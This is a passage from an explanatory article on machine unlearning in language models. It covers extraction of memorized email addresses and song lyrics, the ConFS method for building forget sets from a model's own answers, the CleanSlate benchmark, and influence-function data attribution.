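Borkar and colleagues trained ten models from the same starting point, the first with 10% of a set of addresses, the next with 20%, and so on up to all of them. They could extract 57 addresses from the model trained on half the set and 283 from the model trained on all of it, about five times as many from twice the data. Adding addresses also exposed more of the earlier ones. The model trained on the full set revealed over seven times as many of the first 10% as the model trained on those alone.

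These figures are for outputs in which the model picked each token at random from the 40 most likely. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the number of leaks still rose, but less steeply. Random sampling also extracted far more in total, and in one comparison it extracted over 800 times as many addresses. Commercial chatbots usually include some randomness, so a scan that uses only greedy decoding can miss most of what ordinary users could see.

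The most important experiment for unlearning tested removal. Borkar and colleagues extracted all the addresses they could with greedy decoding, deleted them from the data and fine-tuned the original model again. This is exact unlearning, the strongest form of removal. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. The researchers repeated the process, and the same 25,000 prompts stopped producing addresses only after the fourth round.

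Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining can change a model slightly even with identical data, so Borkar and colleagues trained five more models without deleting anything. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these five did.

The newly exposed addresses were already close to extractable in the first model, which assigned them a relatively high probability. Borkar and colleagues suggest that the more strongly memorized addresses had kept them from appearing. This explains which addresses appear next, but not in detail why removing one address makes another more likely to appear.

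The experiments used only email addresses and mostly a small model from 2019, although assisted memorization also appeared in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B. Borkar and colleagues did not test approximate methods such as gradient ascent. Chu and colleagues measured whether CodeEraser removed the chosen secrets and whether the model could still write code, but not whether other secrets had become easier to extract. This is a serious gap because almost all practical unlearning is approximate.

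### When to scan again

The CNIL recommends regular checks without setting an interval. These experiments suggest tying them to particular events instead.

| Event | Why the old scan is out of date | What to scan |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, even on harmless text | Text with similar names can make older details extractable | All earlier training data, starting with names that also occur in the new text |
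| Retraining with more personal data | Older addresses leaked more often in Borkar and colleagues' tests | Old and new data |
| Any removal, including full retraining | Other addresses appeared after each of the first rounds | Everything left in the data, with old and new prompts |
| Release of a different saved copy | Models forget some details during training and recover others | The copy that users will get |
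| New decoding settings or a document search | More randomness or added context changes what the model reveals | Above all, details near the cut-off |
| A better detector or extraction method | The old scan may have missed whole types of data | The training data again, and then the model |

Fine-tuning is the easiest of these events to overlook. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may test only whether the model leaks those documents. Borkar and colleagues' results show that it should also test for leaks of the original training data. If another developer trained the original model and never published its corpus, the company may need that developer to run the scan.

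A developer can reduce the computation needed for repeated scans by keeping the score of every detail it tests, not just those that leaked. Satvaty and colleagues found that added context mainly affects passages near the cut-off, and Borkar and colleagues found the newly exposed addresses there too. After a small change, a developer could test these borderline cases first. It could also look for names that appear in both the new text and the old personal data. Borkar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on such overlaps, and it recognised 87% of the addresses that later became extractable.

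A full scan would still be necessary before a major release, because a shortlist omits any details that the first scan missed. Chu and colleagues needed less than six hours on one GPU to scan models with up to 350 million parameters. If the time grows in proportion to model size, a model with 7 billion parameters would take about five days on the same hardware, or a few hours on several dozen GPUs.

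## Asking the model itself: the ConFS method

A company that adapts somebody else's open model usually has no training corpus to scan. A person who asks the company to remove her data can list facts about herself, but she can't see which ones the model has learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026), by Miso Kim, Georu Lee and colleagues, tests what happens when her list is wrong and proposes ConFS ("confession to forget set"), which builds the list from the model's own answers.

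Miso Kim and colleagues call the gap between a request and the model's knowledge forget-set misalignment. Under unlearning occurs when the request leaves out facts that the model has memorized, which can still leak afterwards. Out-of-knowledge unlearning occurs when the request includes facts that the model never learned, so the developer changes parameters needlessly. One request can have both faults. Suppose a model has learned Mirela Dosk's occupation and home town but not her blood type. If she asks the developer to remove her occupation and blood type, her home town stays in the model, and the developer makes needless changes to remove her blood type.

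### What a wrong request does

To measure both effects, Miso Kim and colleagues used TOFU's fictitious authors. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on all 20 facts about each of 180 authors, but on only ten facts about each of the other 20 authors. For these 20, the removal request covered only five of the ten facts. A second version added five facts per author that the model had never been trained on.

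They ran 60 steps of gradient ascent with each request and measured the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers.

| Facts | Before | After a request for learned facts only | After adding never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the 180 other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

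With the first request, the model's knowledge of the omitted facts fell only about as much as its knowledge of facts about unrelated authors. Removing half of what the model had learned about a person therefore had almost no specific effect on the other half.

Adding never-learned facts hardly changed the result for the requested facts, but it did much more damage to unrelated ones. The requested facts ended up 0.35 below the unrelated ones after the first request and only 0.12 below after the second, so more of their fall came from general damage. The extra damage is less visible in the text the model writes. The overlap between its answers about the other authors and the correct answers fell from 0.99 to 0.64 after the first request and to 0.61 after the second.

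Real people's data may also behave differently, because a model learns it during its main training. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared invented people added by fine-tuning with celebrities the model already knew. When an invented person was removed, three of the five unlearning methods damaged the model's knowledge of other invented people more than its general knowledge. There was no such difference for the celebrities. Tests on TOFU may therefore overstate how much a badly drawn request harms the model's knowledge of other people.

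### The gradient explanation

Miso Kim and colleagues explain both effects by comparing gradients. The loss on a set of facts is the average NLL of the correct answers. Its gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient ascent multiplies the forget set's gradient by a small learning rate η and adds the result to the parameters. For one small step, the loss on any set of facts D then changes by approximately:

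change in loss on D ≈ η × ⟨g_F, g_D⟩

Here g_F is the gradient for the forget set and g_D is the gradient for D. The brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two gradients and adds up the results. Removing the forget set also removes D if the gradients point in similar directions, but hardly changes D if they are at right angles.

For example, a model might have two parameters and a learning rate of 0.1. If the gradient is (4, 1) for learned facts and (0, 9) for never-learned facts, a request with equal numbers of each uses the average, (2, 5).

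| Facts | Gradient | Rise in loss, learned facts only | Rise in loss, never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | (4, 1) | 0.1 × (4×4 + 1×1) = 1.70 | 0.1 × (2×4 + 5×1) = 1.30 |
| Learned but omitted | (0, 1.2) | 0.1 × (4×0 + 1×1.2) = 0.12 | 0.1 × (2×0 + 5×1.2) = 0.60 |
| Unrelated | (0, 1) | 0.1 × (4×0 + 1×1) = 0.10 | 0.1 × (2×0 + 5×1) = 0.50 |

Subtracting the rise for unrelated facts separates targeted forgetting from general damage. The first request has a targeted effect of 1.60 on the requested facts and only 0.02 on the omitted ones. When the request includes facts the model never learned, the targeted effect on the requested facts halves to 0.80, and the rise for unrelated facts is five times as large.

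The real gradients behaved similarly. The targeted effect on requested facts rose sharply during the run, while the effect on omitted facts stayed near zero. Never-learned facts had a far larger inner product with the unrelated authors' facts than learned facts did.

Part of the reason is the size of the gradients. The gradient for the correct token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This gradient starts at 0.005 for a token with a probability of 0.995 and at 0.9 for one with a probability of 0.1, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on facts the model hasn't learned.

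The formula holds only for a single small step, so the researchers recalculated the gradients throughout the run. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) had earlier used similar comparisons to judge unlearning methods, and the new experiment applies the idea to the request.

### Letting the model write the forget set

*RWKU* had already worked without a list from the user. The benchmark supplies no text about its 200 famous people, because the original training passages are hard to find and handling them again could leak them. For their own experiments, Jin and colleagues had each model write descriptions of a person and used those as the forget set. They then tested the unlearned model with 13,131 fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial prompts of nine kinds. Another 11,379 items test whether the model keeps related knowledge. For example, a model that has forgotten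 Stephen King should still name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*.

The self-written text worked at least as well as Wikipedia pages about the same people. Llama 3 8B recovered 79.6% of each correct answer before unlearning and about 42% after gradient ascent with either source. On neighbouring knowledge, its score fell from 90.7% to 79.0% with self-written text and to 68.1% with Wikipedia. On the smaller Phi-3 Mini, self-written text removed much more of the target knowledge but did slightly more damage to its neighbours. Jin and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia pages include a lot of irrelevant material, while a model's own text is closer to what it has memorized, an explanation that fits the gradient account. *SHRED* (2026), an unlearning method, still uses the benchmark alongside TOFU.

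Ma and colleagues instead had the model write questions about a person, answer them, and repeatedly check its own answers. They kept only the question-answer pairs it consistently accepted. These lists worked less well than the true facts in most tests. Replacing some of the generated pairs with true ones improved forgetting without further harm to the model. Making the generated list longer also improved forgetting, but with most methods it damaged the model's other abilities.

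Longer lists also required many more rounds of questioning. Producing 20 usable pairs about a person took 6.45 rounds on average, while producing 40 took 35.75. Coverage of the true facts, scored by similarity of meaning, rose only from 0.31 to 0.41.

### From a name to a list of questions

ConFS starts with a step called confession. The model receives a person's name and an instruction to recall everything about the person without speculating. It answers five times, with some randomness, because one answer rarely includes everything.

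GPT-4o then turns the claims into triples of subject, relation and object, the form WikiMem also uses. For example, if the model writes that Mirela Dosk is a beekeeper and the author of the (invented) book *The Winter Hive*, the triples are (Mirela Dosk, occupation, beekeeper) and (Mirela Dosk, authored work, *The Winter Hive*). If an object still combines several facts, such as a university and a degree, GPT-4o splits it. It has instructions to use only what the model wrote.

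Some objects have attributes of their own, such as a book's publication year. The next step, reconfession, prompts the original model for these attributes, for example the year *The Winter Hive* came out. The model outputs a year or "UNKNOWN", which ends that line of questioning.

GPT-4o writes one question for each simple fact and two for each fact with an added attribute. The list now includes "What is Mirela Dosk's occupation?" with the answer "beekeeper" and a question about the year of her book.

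Finally, ConFS tries to discard answers that the model made up. The original model answers each question five more times, and a small language model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the one on the list. If the average is 0.7 or more, ConFS drops the question. This rule is lenient. Suppose the list gives 2011 as the year of the book, and the five new answers are 2011, 2011, 2009, 2014 and 2016. If each different year counts as a certain contradiction, the average is 0.6 and the question stays, even though three of the five new answers disagree with the list.

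The whole procedure took about four minutes per TOFU author on one graphics processor. The resulting questions and answers can be used with any standard unlearning method.

### How close the list comes to the ideal one

On TOFU, the ideal forget set is known to be the 400 question-answer pairs used to train the model on 20 authors. Miso Kim and colleagues compared it with three lists made without access to those pairs. They made one with ConFS, one by following *RWKU*'s procedure, and one by free recall, which means telling a model to write as many question-answer pairs about the author as possible. A question matched only if it covered the same attribute and value as an ideal pair.

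| Forget set | Questions | Ideal facts found | Questions matching an ideal fact | Rise in loss on other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% | 3.53 |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% | 0.31 |
| ConFS | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% | 0.11 |

ConFS was clearly the best of the three, but it missed most of the ideal facts. By a slightly different count, 54% of its questions were about facts outside the ideal set, compared with 68% for the RWKU-style list and 91% for free recall. ConFS also did the least damage to other authors, followed by the RWKU-style list and then free recall.

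The consistency check accounts for much of the improvement. Before the check, ConFS had 757 questions, and only 22.7% of them matched an ideal fact. Reconfession helped less, raising the share of ideal facts found from 34.5% to 37.5%.

Strict matching understates ConFS's coverage. An ideal answer may contain several facts that ConFS spreads over separate questions, in which case none of those questions counts as a match. In more than half of the missed cases, ConFS had found at least part of the answer. But partial matches can be weak. For example, one ideal answer gives Dhaka as an author's birthplace, while the corresponding ConFS question asks where he is located.

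The next table shows how well the lists worked for removal, measured by the probability of correct answers after unlearning. Before unlearning, this probability was 0.99 for both groups of authors. A good result is low for the target authors and high for the others.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent, targets | Gradient ascent, others | Gradient difference, targets | Gradient difference, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
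| Ideal | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.448 | 0.843 |
| Free recall | 0.540 | 0.527 | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| RWKU-style | 0.385 | 0.368 | 0.633 | 0.768 |
| ConFS | 0.372 | 0.621 | 0.521 | 0.781 |

With gradient difference, which also trains on a retain set, the ideal list separated the two groups best and ConFS came second. With gradient ascent alone, even the ideal list damaged the model's knowledge of the other authors almost as much as its knowledge of the targets. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of the facts after they have become improbable, so a run can go too far even with a perfect list. This also happened on CLEAR, a version of TOFU with synthetic face photographs, where gradient ascent reduced the probability of correct answers about the people to be kept from 0.18 to about 0.03 or less with every list.

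Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that, for some learning algorithms, no method that sees only the model and a correct forget set can always match retraining.

On real people, ConFS lost most of its advantage, except when the model was trained to refuse. The researchers removed ten of *RWKU*'s celebrities, one at a time. With gradient ascent, ConFS reduced the score on direct questions from 0.521 to 0.060, and the RWKU-style list reduced it to 0.065. Negative preference optimization gave 0.080 with both. Differences this small, averaged over ten people, are weak evidence for either list. With refusal training, ConFS reduced the score to 0.368, while the RWKU-style list had no effect on it, but ConFS damaged neighbouring knowledge slightly more.

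### Consistent errors

The consistency check tests whether the model repeats an answer, which is poor evidence that the answer is true. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), models answered trivia and science questions once with their most likely answer and 15 more times with some randomness. Some wrong answers were repeated every time. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many consistent errors. A detector based on agreement between answers was no better than guessing at telling consistent errors from correct answers, with an AUC between 0.36 and 0.54.

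Miso Kim and colleagues accept this. They count a claim as memorized if the model consistently produces it when asked, whether or not it is true, because a falsehood the model keeps repeating will reach users just as a true fact would. Under this definition, ConFS could have listed ChatGPT's false murder story for removal without anyone reporting it to the developer.

It is less clear whether false items on the list do any harm. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar method called MAGE, which prompts the model about a person ten times, keeps the names and events that recur, and prompts it about those in turn. MAGE then uses the resulting network of names and events to generate questions whose answer is the person, such as which artist released "Blank Space". When Li and colleagues varied the share of correct items in the forget set from 0% to 100%,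 the results of gradient ascent hardly changed.

Collateral damage may depend on the probability the model assigns to a statement, whether or not the statement is true. That would reconcile this result with the damage from never-learned facts on TOFU. MAGE's false items came from the model itself and concerned things it had mentioned repeatedly, while the never-learned TOFU facts came from outside, and the model probably gave them low probabilities. Free recall's poor results fit this explanation, since it kept everything the model wrote without checking whether the model would repeat it.

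A model may also guess consistently, giving the same answer for anyone with a similar name, as several models did with "ambidextrous" in the LMP2 study. Unlike WikiMem, ConFS does not correct for similar names, so the guess would pass the check and enter the forget set. An auditor could run the procedure again on an invented name of the same origin and set aside any answers that appear for both names.

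### Facts that the model doesn't volunteer

Confession can only find what the model writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who a person married or who wrote a book, from each of three open models. It also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. By this measure, the models had on average 40% more knowledge than their output probabilities revealed. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

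ConFS prompts the model with its opening question five times. A fact that doesn't appear in 1,000 answers is unlikely to reach an ordinary user, but another prompt or further training might bring it out. The developer of an open model has more reason to worry about this, because anyone can inspect the model's activations.

The kind of question also affects what an audit finds. MAGE follows names and events from one answer to the next, and on TOFU it recovered an author's books, awards and year of birth. It missed the parents' occupations, which plain questioning had found, and neither approach recovered the author's gender. Separate questions about standard attributes, such as WikiMem's 243 properties, could recover some of these missing details.

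Refusals can hide much more. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B trained to say it didn't know recovered 13.4% of the correct answers when asked directly, but 72.7% when given fill-in-the-blank sentences. ConFS might therefore extract almost nothing from a chatbot that declines to discuss private individuals. For the same reason, running ConFS again is a poor way to check whether refusal training has removed the content.

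### A new file of personal data

ConFS gathers facts about a named person that are scattered through a model's parameters into an organized file. Li and colleagues point out that asking users to supply a forget set risks leaks and abuse, since someone could submit another person's data. ConFS needs only a name, so users don't have to upload a forget set, but the developer still has to protect the resulting file and decide when to delete it.

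In the main experiments, the model's claims also went to GPT-4o, a commercial service run by another company. A developer can avoid this by running a smaller model, such as Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, on its own hardware. When Miso Kim and colleagues used these models instead, the match with the ideal list was only slightly worse. *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning* (2026) proposes removing personal data using synthetic stand-ins, also without the original training data.

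Anyone can run the same questions on an open model to compile a profile of someone else. A developer should therefore check who is asking before running an audit on request. Shared names are a problem here too, so MAGE lets the user add a short description of the person.

The people in these experiments were either fictitious authors, whose facts the model had just learned, or celebrities, who appeared often in its training data. A private person mentioned on two or three web pages is a harder case, since the model may produce her address only when a prompt resembles one of those pages.

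## From a removal request to a forget set: the CleanSlate benchmark on songs and books

When a songwriter asks a developer to stop a model from reproducing a song, the developer knows the lyrics but must still choose passages for the forget set, and the lyrics may appear in thousands of training documents. Jha and colleagues at Stanford University call this step forget set curation. In August 2026 they released CleanSlate, a benchmark that tests it on songs and books. None of the forget sets they tried removed the requested works without affecting other works.

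The goal is to stop a model from reproducing a work's text while keeping its ability to answer questions about the work. For example, a model that no longer reproduces *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* should still answer correctly that the Dursleys make Harry sleep in the cupboard under the stairs.

### When a passage counts as extractable

CleanSlate uses probabilistic extraction, a test from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). The auditor gives the model the start of a passage (the prefix) and calculates the probability that it continues with exactly the original text (the suffix):

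p = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(last token | all earlier text)

A passage is extractable if p is at least 0.001, which corresponds to an NLL of 6.9. At that threshold, a user who entered the prefix 1,000 times would get the exact suffix once on average.

For example, an invented lyric might continue "over the old canal tonight", with one token per word and probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The product is 0.18, so the model would write the line about once in every five or six attempts. If "new" is slightly more likely than "old", a test that follows only the most likely token would never produce the line and so would miss the memorization.

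Suppose unlearning then lowers the probability of "canal" to 0.003. The product falls to 0.0008, and the passage no longer counts as extractable. But the model would still finish the line for a user who typed "canal" herself. CleanSlate detects some of these cases because it tests a new window of text every ten characters, so some windows include "canal" in the prefix.

The threshold comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025). They checked it by testing Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to 0.001. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it reproduced from one such book were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible.

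These checks used suffixes of 50 tokens, which reach the threshold only if the model gives each token a probability of about 87% on average. CleanSlate's suffixes are 100 characters long, or roughly 25 tokens, so an average of about 76% is enough. The shorter test is easier to pass without memorization. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 32B both gave high probabilities to parts of "Drive", a song The Weeknd released in 2025, after both models were trained. Its chorus is so repetitive that the prefix already contains nearly the same words as the suffix, and in such cases there are no memorized lyrics to unlearn.

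A model's average memorization across many works is a poor guide to how much it has memorized of any one. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages that the model had at least a 50% chance of reproducing covered 43% of the first *Harry Potter* book but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta over its training data. Cooper and colleagues got the model to write out a nearly complete copy of *Harry Potter* from the first few words. A developer who receives a removal request therefore has to test the specific work on the specific model.

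### The works, the questions and the models

CleanSlate contains 4,616 songs from Billboard's annual Hot 100 charts between 1970 and 2025, and 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg. Jha and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they drew a removal request of 50 works at random from those with at least 5% extractable windows, though only 38 works qualified for OLMo 3 7B. They used all the other works in the benchmark to measure collateral damage.

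Most of the text was not extractable, even in the requested works. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce 7% of their windows (599 of 8,513). Choruses often passed the threshold while verses did not, and different models reproduced different passages.

The benchmark includes 12,088 questions about the content of the works, to check that models retain facts about them after unlearning. A language model wrote the questions from the texts, and the team kept only those that at least one of two other models could answer without seeing the text. This favours well-known facts, though the tested models answered only 22 to 35% of the questions before unlearning. The team also measured general abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and programming.

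### How a song spreads through a corpus

The team found the lyrics of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" on lyrics websites, but also in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob, an answer on a programming forum that used them as filler text, and a restaurant review that worked the chorus into a description of a sandwich.

To measure this spread, Jha and colleagues calculated coverage, the share of a work's words that lie inside an exact match of at least a given length. They searched about 10 billion tokens used in a late phase of OLMo 3's training. Matches of five words or more covered 94.2% of the song, and matches of 25 words or more covered 56.4%. The matching text came from at least 147 documents.

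Song lyrics spread quickly online. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained all of its lyrics, in matching passages of at least 50 words. Some lines appeared more than 10,000 times.

Matching text in the corpus can also be older than the song. About 20% of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matches older text in stretches of seven words or more, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A developer who put every match into the forget set would also be trying to remove the poem from the model.

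Coverage is a rough measure, because many five-word matches are ordinary phrases and a difference in capitalisation or spacing is enough to hide a real copy.

### Why a matching document may not be the cause

The model did not necessarily learn the lyrics from a document that contains them, and deleting every exact match may not stop it from reproducing them. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete word for word. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of the passages.

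They searched for the sources of some of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates in every case. Copies that differed by as little as a comma or a spelling had escaped deletion. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the memorized passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which exists in numerous slightly different versions.

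A stricter filter also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage. About 1% of the passages survived this filter, mostly predictable sequences such as counting in Roman numerals. The filter removed a lot of unrelated text, so a developer who used it to build a forget set would risk much more collateral damage.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on many corrupted copies of a text, each with about half its tokens replaced at random. A model with only 0.5 billion parameters could then reproduce the original exactly. No single copy contained a long stretch of the text, so a search for exact matches would have found almost nothing.

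### From search results to training passages

Jha and colleagues built forget sets with two kinds of search. BM25, a standard ranking formula, scores a document by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. They ran it on part of OLMo 3's main training data and separately on the smaller late-phase collection. Infini-gram finds the longest exact matches, and they used it only on the late-phase collection.

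For BM25, they cut documents into segments of up to 2,000 characters and kept the 100 highest-ranked for each work. They then took up to 128 windows per work from these segments, starting with as many as four from each. The windows are evenly spaced, so they may not contain any lyrics. Four windows from the restaurant review might contain only prose about the sandwich. With Infini-gram, each window must include the middle of an exact match.

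The team searched training data from the developer of the two OLMo models and used it as a stand-in for the training data of the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron models. A developer with no suitable corpus could build a forget set from the model's own answers, as in *Confess What You Know*.

The team first tried unlearning with SimNPO, a simpler form of negative preference optimization that omits the comparison to the original model. With the BM25 forget sets from the main training data, the number of extractable windows fell by an average of 21.4% for the requested works and 23.4% for works nobody had asked to remove. Forget sets from the other searches did no better.

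Results differed widely between models, which the average does not show. Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B hardly changed. OLMo 3 32B lost 43% of the extractable windows in the requested works and 31% in the others. It was the only model that consistently lost a larger share in the requested works. Llama 3.1 8B lost 29% of the extractable windows in the requested works (about 170) and 51% in the rest of the benchmark (about 5,700).

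### Other methods, and a forget set made from the test itself

Other methods produced very different results with the same forget sets. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate a copy of itself with the score of each correct next token lowered. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random direction.

The team also tried an "evaluation-aware curator", which does no searching and puts every window of the requested works into the forget set, including those used in the test. It would be an unfair competitor to the searches, but it shows whether better searching could solve the problem.

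The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. The middle columns show the fall in extractable windows, and the last shows the average change on six tests of general ability, in percentage points.

| Forget set | Method | Requested works | Other works | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, main training data | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| BM25, main training data | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
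| BM25, main training data | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Infini-gram | SimNPO | 7.9% | 20.6% | −0.4 |
| Infini-gram | UNDIAL | 84.5% | 79.0% | −2.0 |
| Infini-gram | RMU | 34.8% | 44.3% | −17.6 |
| Test windows | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test windows | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Test windows | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

A BM25 forget set was enough for UNDIAL to suppress almost all of the requested text, so the searches had found usable material. Some of SimNPO's weakness may come from its gentler settings. It went through each forget set once and gave it an eighth of the weight of the retain set, while UNDIAL went through it twice and weighted the two sets equally.

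With the test windows as the forget set, SimNPO removed nearly everything the request covered, but it severely damaged some models. Llama 3.1 8B could no longer reproduce any extractable window from any work in the benchmark, and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 65% to 27%. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on questions about the works fell from 35% to 13%, so it lost much of the factual knowledge it was supposed to keep.

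These losses may not be very stable. Under SimNPO, Llama lost an average of 10.4 points of general ability when the request covered 50 works, but only 1.5 points when it covered 100. A larger request would normally do at least as much damage, so the exact size of the loss probably depends on details of the run.

### Why other songs disappeared too

Jha and colleagues suggest that works share supporting text in the corpus, so removing one work weakens the model's memorization of others. Songs share many stock phrases, and SimNPO suppressed 99.5% of extractable windows in other songs but only 66.9% in other books when the test windows were the forget set. However, each request contained only one or two books on average.

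The model may also have learned a simpler rule, not to continue any lyrics. The retain set would have done little to prevent this, because it consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages in every experiment, and so nothing in training rewarded the model for continuing other songs. An obvious next step would be to try a retain set that includes lyrics from works outside the request.

The forget set made from test windows was also much larger than it needed to be. For Llama, it contained 8,513 windows, but the model could reproduce only 599 of them. In the ConFS experiments, adding facts that a model had never learned increased the damage to unrelated facts. Passages that the model cannot reproduce might have a similar effect here, but the team did not test a forget set containing only passages it could reproduce.

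Whether the lost songs count as damage depends on what the developer wants. UNDIAL suppressed the requested works completely, along with most others, without reducing the model's average ability. A company that never wants its chatbot to print lyrics might be happy with that result, but a company that has licensed some of the songs would not be, and neither would a user who wants a passage from a book that is out of copyright.

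### Tracing an output to its causes

A better forget set might contain the training texts that actually caused the output. Researchers call the search for these texts data attribution, and the best-known tools for it are influence functions. An influence function estimates how the NLL of an output would change if the developer removed one training text and trained the model again:

influence of text z on output q = g_q · H⁻¹ · g_z

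Here g_q and g_z are the gradients for the output and the training text, as in the analysis of ConFS. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse gives less weight to parameters that the rest of the training data strongly constrains.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its output's gradient is (2, 1). Text A has the gradient (2, 0) and text B has (0, 3). Without a curvature correction, A scores 2×2 = 4 and B scores 1×3 = 3. If the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the correction lowers A's score to 4/4 = 1 and leaves B's at 3, so B becomes the more influential text.

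For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used such an approximation for a model of this size and all 365 million texts in its training data, about 160 billion tokens. They compressed each text's gradient to 65,536 numbers. At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients for all the texts come to 48 terabytes.

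The full training data of OLMo 2 32B has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Storing its gradients in the same way would take more than 400 terabytes, which a large company could manage. Calculating them is the bigger obstacle, because the developer would have to run every training text through the model again, which takes roughly as much compute as training it. The developer could reuse the results for later requests, but they would become outdated as the model changed. *LoRIF* (2026) reports influence scores for a model with 70 billion parameters, but only over 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

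Text search takes far less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares a chatbot's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds. Its index lists every position in that data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It then displays the longest and most unusual matches. Its developers warn users not to treat the documents it finds as causes of the answer.

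Small changes can also defeat it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many files share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

### How well attribution finds the right texts

Even when developers have the compute for influence functions, the results may not make a good forget set. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, while their influence method was better at finding texts that made the model more likely to produce it. Many of those texts reinforced common names or typical kinds of answer, so putting them in a forget set could damage the model's ordinary knowledge.

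Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this with small models. They trained one version on a full corpus and another without the sentences that supported certain facts, then looked at facts that only the full version had learned. At most 35% of the ten texts ranked most influential mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 19% of one method's top texts mentioned both parts and 66% mentioned only one. The researchers warn that errors like these could lead developers to remove the wrong data.

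Repetition makes attribution harder, which is a problem for songs. If 1,000 pages contain the same chorus, each has little influence, because removing it alone changes almost nothing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on documents about invented programming functions and measured what share of the right documents each attribution method found. As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, the share fell from about 90% to under 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

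They traced part of the problem to the gradients. As in the ConFS experiments, gradients are small for tokens the model already predicts confidently, so a thoroughly memorized lyric produces almost no gradient. Correcting for this and scoring each document only by its most relevant tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. However, most of the evidence comes from artificial facts in a small fine-tuning set.

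In *GRACE*, Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) use gradients to choose both the forget set and the retain set. In one test, they hid 100 passages about *Harry Potter* among about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and gave the method ten example passages. For the forget set, the method picks texts whose combined gradient resembles that of the examples. For the retain set, it subtracts the part of each remaining text's gradient that points in the forget direction, then uses what is left to select a varied sample of texts. The models usually kept more of their abilities than with earlier selection methods, at a similar level of forgetting. Finding these passages among 15,000 unrelated texts is much easier than finding one song in a web crawl, but choosing the retain set this way addresses a weakness of the CleanSlate experiments.

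### What carries over to a person's data

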